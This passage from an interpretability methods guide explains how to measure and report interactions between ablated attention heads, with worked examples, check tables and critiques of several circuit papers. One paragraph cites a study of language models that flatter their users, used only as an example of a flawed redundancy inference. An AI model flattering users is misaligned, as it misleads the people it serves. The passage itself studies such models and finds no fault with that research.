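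*SPEX* (2025), from the same research group, moved to the ±1 coefficients. It uses ideas from error-correcting codes and can handle more than 1,000 inputs, but it can fail if the coefficients are not sparse. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five inputs. ProxySPEX, the tree-based method of Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs for the same accuracy.

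The saving comes from also assuming that when an interaction is large, the terms for its subsets are usually large too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, one with film reviews and one with image captions. On average, when they removed one input from a leading interaction, the remaining set was also among the leading terms more than 80% of the time. Decision trees find this pattern easily because they add one variable at a time. The trees did worse on simulated functions whose interactions were sparse but didn't follow this pattern.

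Some of this hierarchy may come from the coding. An AND of ten components has one nonzero dividend, but in the ±1 coding it has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, one for every subset. It therefore looks perfectly hierarchical, although no smaller set of components has any effect by itself. Parity is the opposite case, because its only nonzero coefficient is the one for all ten components together.

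The pruning experiment on Llama 3.1 8B covered attention heads from early, middle and late layers. At each of three pruning levels, the heads chosen with ProxySPEX did better than both Lasso's choice and the best of 5,000 random selections. This is good evidence that the interactions help to predict the effect of removing many heads at once. It does not confirm any particular interaction, because many small, poorly estimated terms can together produce a good selection.

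Butler and colleagues also give formulas for converting the ±1 coefficients into dividends and into a set of OR terms, so in principle one fit gives both kinds of interaction. But the conversion adds up the coefficients of all larger sets and doubles the total once for each member of the set, so small errors can grow.

A sparse fit can fail badly on the ten-component AND. At p = 1/2, all ten components are intact in only one run out of 1,024 on average, so a few hundred random runs will probably not include that state. Each coefficient is also only about 0.001, so a sparse fit would discard them all. The fit would predict nearly every random run correctly but contain no interactions, even though removing any one of the ten components from the intact network destroys the output.

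## Matching the decomposition to the question and reporting the result

An accurate fit to random ablations can miss what the intact network depends on, as the ten-component AND shows, so the question should determine which decomposition to use.

### The order of decisions

1. State the question, including the state of the rest of the network. "Do A and B interact?" has two answers in the running example, but "Can B replace A while C is working?" has one.
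2. Fix the output measure. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure that is not near its limit, because accuracy near 100% can hide changes in confidence that leave the predicted token the same.
3. Choose the replacement value, and check that the code removes exactly what it should. Li and colleagues, for example, specify that zeroing a head leaves in place the constant that all heads in its layer share.
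4. Choose the reference state or background distribution.
5. Run every state on the same prompts and save the result for each prompt. If the experiment also selects the components, measure their effects on prompts that played no part in the selection, and compare them with similar control components.
6. Check for the problems listed below.
7. Report the result together with all of these choices.

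### Which reference fits which question

| Question | Choice | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| What would removing these parts do to the working model? | intact reference | A–B contrast of −3 |
| Which parts suffice when everything else is off? | ablated reference | A–B contrast of +1 |
| Which interactions matter across many partial ablations, as in pruning? | ANOVA at the keep probability that the pruning will use | average A–B contrast of −2.6 at p = 0.9 |
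| Which parts are backups for a known set? | each part's effect before and after removing the set | removing B costs 0 while A is intact and 3 once A is gone |

The intact reference suits the first question because everything outside the set under study keeps working in every run.

The run-table entry v(S) shows whether the components in S are sufficient, and the dividends from the ablated reference explain that result. A and C together produce the full output of 3, all of which comes from their pair dividend. The experimenter must also decide whether a kept component computes its activation from its inputs in the ablated network or has its activation copied from an intact run. In the IOI circuit, Aghilar and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 has almost no effect by itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied the same head's activation from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt,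 and the logit difference rose by 2.575. One likely reason for the gap is that the copied activation already contains the information from the S-Inhibition heads, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

Replacing that head's activation in a normal run reduces performance by only 0.294, so a head that can do much of the task may still be nearly dispensable. The choice of reference matters less when the two states are close together. Across all heads, the rankings from these two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a task where the two prompts differ by one word, but only 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

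For pruning, the average contrasts at the planned keep probability show how heads interact in networks of about the size that pruning will leave, and the variance components show which interactions can safely be left out of a prediction. But pruning removes the lowest-scoring heads rather than choosing heads at random, so a background in which each head is kept or removed independently is only an approximation. Once a candidate set has been chosen, removing it and measuring the result directly is better.

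Finding backup heads requires measuring each head's effect both before and after the name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads only by their effect after the removal and froze the top eight, the margin fell by 0.03. Freezing the eight heads whose effect grew most lowered it by 0.90. The sign of each effect also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 11.2 goes from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24 when the name movers are ablated. Comparing only the sizes of these effects would count this change as a decline.

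A head whose effect grows greatly when other heads are ablated may already have been active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from heads that already oppose the ablated ones in the intact model. The ablation then changes the strength of these heads' output. Measuring what the candidate head writes before the ablation helps to distinguish this case from one in which an inactive head becomes active.

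### Common errors and how to check for them

| Problem | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The sign depends on the reference | a pair is redundant from the intact state but synergistic from the ablated one | compute the contrast from both ends, which takes at most eight runs per pair |
| An average hides opposite effects | the average is near zero, but individual contrasts are large | average the squared contrasts too, or give the largest positive and negative ones |
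| Noise grows with order | the typical size of anchored terms rises about 1.4 times with each order | recompute on new prompts and see whether the same terms are large, with the same signs |
| Two results use different scales | pair terms differ by a factor of about 4 | convert both to contrasts; at p = 1/2, multiply a pair's ±1 coefficient by 4 |
| The labels are reversed | components that can replace each other come out as synergistic | try the formula on an OR gate with outputs 0, 1, 1, 1; the contrast in v is −1 |

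High-order terms can also be large because of real interactions, as in the ten-component AND, so growth with order is a reason to repeat the measurement rather than discard the terms.

Reversed labels are common in published work. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates pairs of heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Ablating both heads of its most "redundant" pair does damage of 0.732, while the damages from ablating each head separately sum to 2.244. If the two heads could replace each other, the joint damage would exceed the sum, so mutual backup doesn't explain the result. At least one head must do damage of 1.122 or more, half the sum, when ablated alone, so ablating the other one as well reduces the damage by at least 0.39.

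*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, makes a similar inference about six heads. Their joint effect was only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects, and the paper concludes that they compensate for each other almost entirely. Heads that all depend on one another would give that result, as A and C do when B is ablated, and so would an output measure that stops growing once the damage is large.

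The sign that indicates redundancy can change even within one paper. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) computes dividends from how varied the heads' attention patterns are over 500 maths problems, without ablating anything. It treats positive values as redundancy for pairs but negative values as redundancy for triples.

The values may also be a product of the sample size. Nearly every pair in the first layer of BERT, an early language model, has a dividend of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the number of problems. The method gives this value whenever each head has a different pattern on every problem, however the heads are related. Under the same condition, every triple has a dividend of −6.215. Doubling the number of problems is an easy check, because a pair value that reflects the sample size will rise by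 about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

### What to report

According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), authors often leave the replacement value, output measure and reference distribution implicit. A reader needs at least the following to interpret an interaction:

- the replacement value and, for means or resampled activations, the prompts they came from
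- the reference state, with a list of everything ablated in it, or the background distribution
- the keep probability, if ablations were random
- the scale: a contrast, a term in a particular state, or a regression coefficient, and in what units
- the sign convention: whether the number measures performance or damage, and which sign means redundancy
- whether averaging over prompts came before or after any squaring or division
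- error bars, and what they treat as one independent observation

Reporting an interaction as a ratio can lose information. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* tabulates the absolute value of each interaction relative to the separate effects, so the table does not show whether the components are redundant or synergistic. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* reports a similar ratio but warns that it is unstable, and bases its conclusion on the interaction itself. It does not interpret its smaller interactions because it measured each only once.

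For the running example, assuming zero as the replacement value, a full account of the A–B result could read:

> We measured the average logit difference with heads A, B and C intact or ablated in all eight combinations, setting ablated heads to zero and leaving the rest of the network intact. We computed the A–B interaction from performance, so a negative value means that the heads can replace each other. With C intact, the interaction is −3 logits, because either head is enough for the full output of 3 and removing both leaves 0. With C ablated, it is +1, because the heads produce an output only together. The average over both states of C (p = 1/2) is −1, a value that occurs in neither. A and B are therefore redundant in the working model but not when C is ablated. We averaged over prompts before computing the interaction, so its sign may differ on some prompts. We treated the eight averages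 as exact and have no error bars. We tried no other replacement value, and we do not know whether B is inactive until A is removed or writes the answer even when A is intact.

### Three circuit papers compared with the list

Three recent papers, which are not a representative sample, show how much a reader can recover from published ablations. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, gives the same caveat about the ten papers it audits.

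#### Groups of reasoning heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, study attention heads that become active when language models learn to reason at length. They set groups of heads to zero in the intact model, partly because their prompts vary so much that it is hard to find a suitable set to average over. They interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Both points are reasonable. They also mention that a pilot that replaced heads with their means barely separated two groups, since ablating either one lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. This is a weaker reason to prefer zeros, because it favours whichever replacement gives the clearer difference.

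Park, Jeong and Kang say only that each group has "around 5 to 10" heads, and their ablation tables have no error bars. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ablating the reasoning heads lowered the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. The test has 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem, and the standard error of a 30% score could be as large as 8 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ablating the reasoning heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

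The tables give results only for whole groups, so a reader cannot compute an interaction between any two heads. Yet the paper claims that a model recruits extra heads to compensate when its reasoning mode is off, which is a claim about interactions. One would test this by ablating the same heads with the mode on and off and comparing the effects. Park, Jeong and Kang ablated them only with the mode off, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30.0% to 36.6%.

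#### A circuit and everything outside it

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, look for small sets of neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects. They replace activations with means, measure the effect with the logit difference, and evaluate on 40 sentence pairs held out from the search. They report faithfulness F, the share of the total effect that remains when only the circuit is intact, and completeness K, the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated.

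These two numbers give the interaction between the circuit and everything outside it, which is 1 − F − K if the fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. A perfect circuit, with F = 1 and K = 0, therefore has no interaction with the rest under this measure. A circuit with F = 0.6 and K = 0 would have a synergy of 0.4, because the circuit and the other neurons score higher together than the sum of their separate scores.

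A reader still cannot recover interactions between neurons inside the circuit, or convert the contrast to logits without knowing the total effect. The definition of mean ablation also doesn't specify which sentences the means are taken over. Means over both singular and plural subjects remove the information about number, while means over singular subjects alone would keep it.

#### All 256 combinations, but no interactions

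Li and colleagues, who study how language models respond to counts of symbols, report their choices most fully. They tested the selected heads with eight combinations of replacement methods. For the order with all the Cs first, the lowest score for removing the effect was 0.52. They computed confidence intervals by resampling distinct pairs of prompts. They gave no intervals for the three symbol orders that produce only one distinct pair, because running the same prompts again adds no evidence about other prompts.

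For each of the four symbol orders, they also took two groups of eight heads and ran all 256 combinations within each group. But the paper reports only summaries, such as how often adding a head to the set lowered the score (17% to 31% of the time). These summaries prove that the score is not additive but don't show which heads interact.

The interactions may come from the score rather than the network, because the score uses the absolute value of the remaining effect. Suppose the remaining effect is 0.1, and removing two more heads would change it by +1 and −1.1. Removing either head moves the effect further from zero, while removing both brings it to exactly zero. The score then shows a strong interaction even though the changes in the logit difference add up. A reader could compute every anchored and ANOVA term for a group's eight heads from its 256 signed logit differences.
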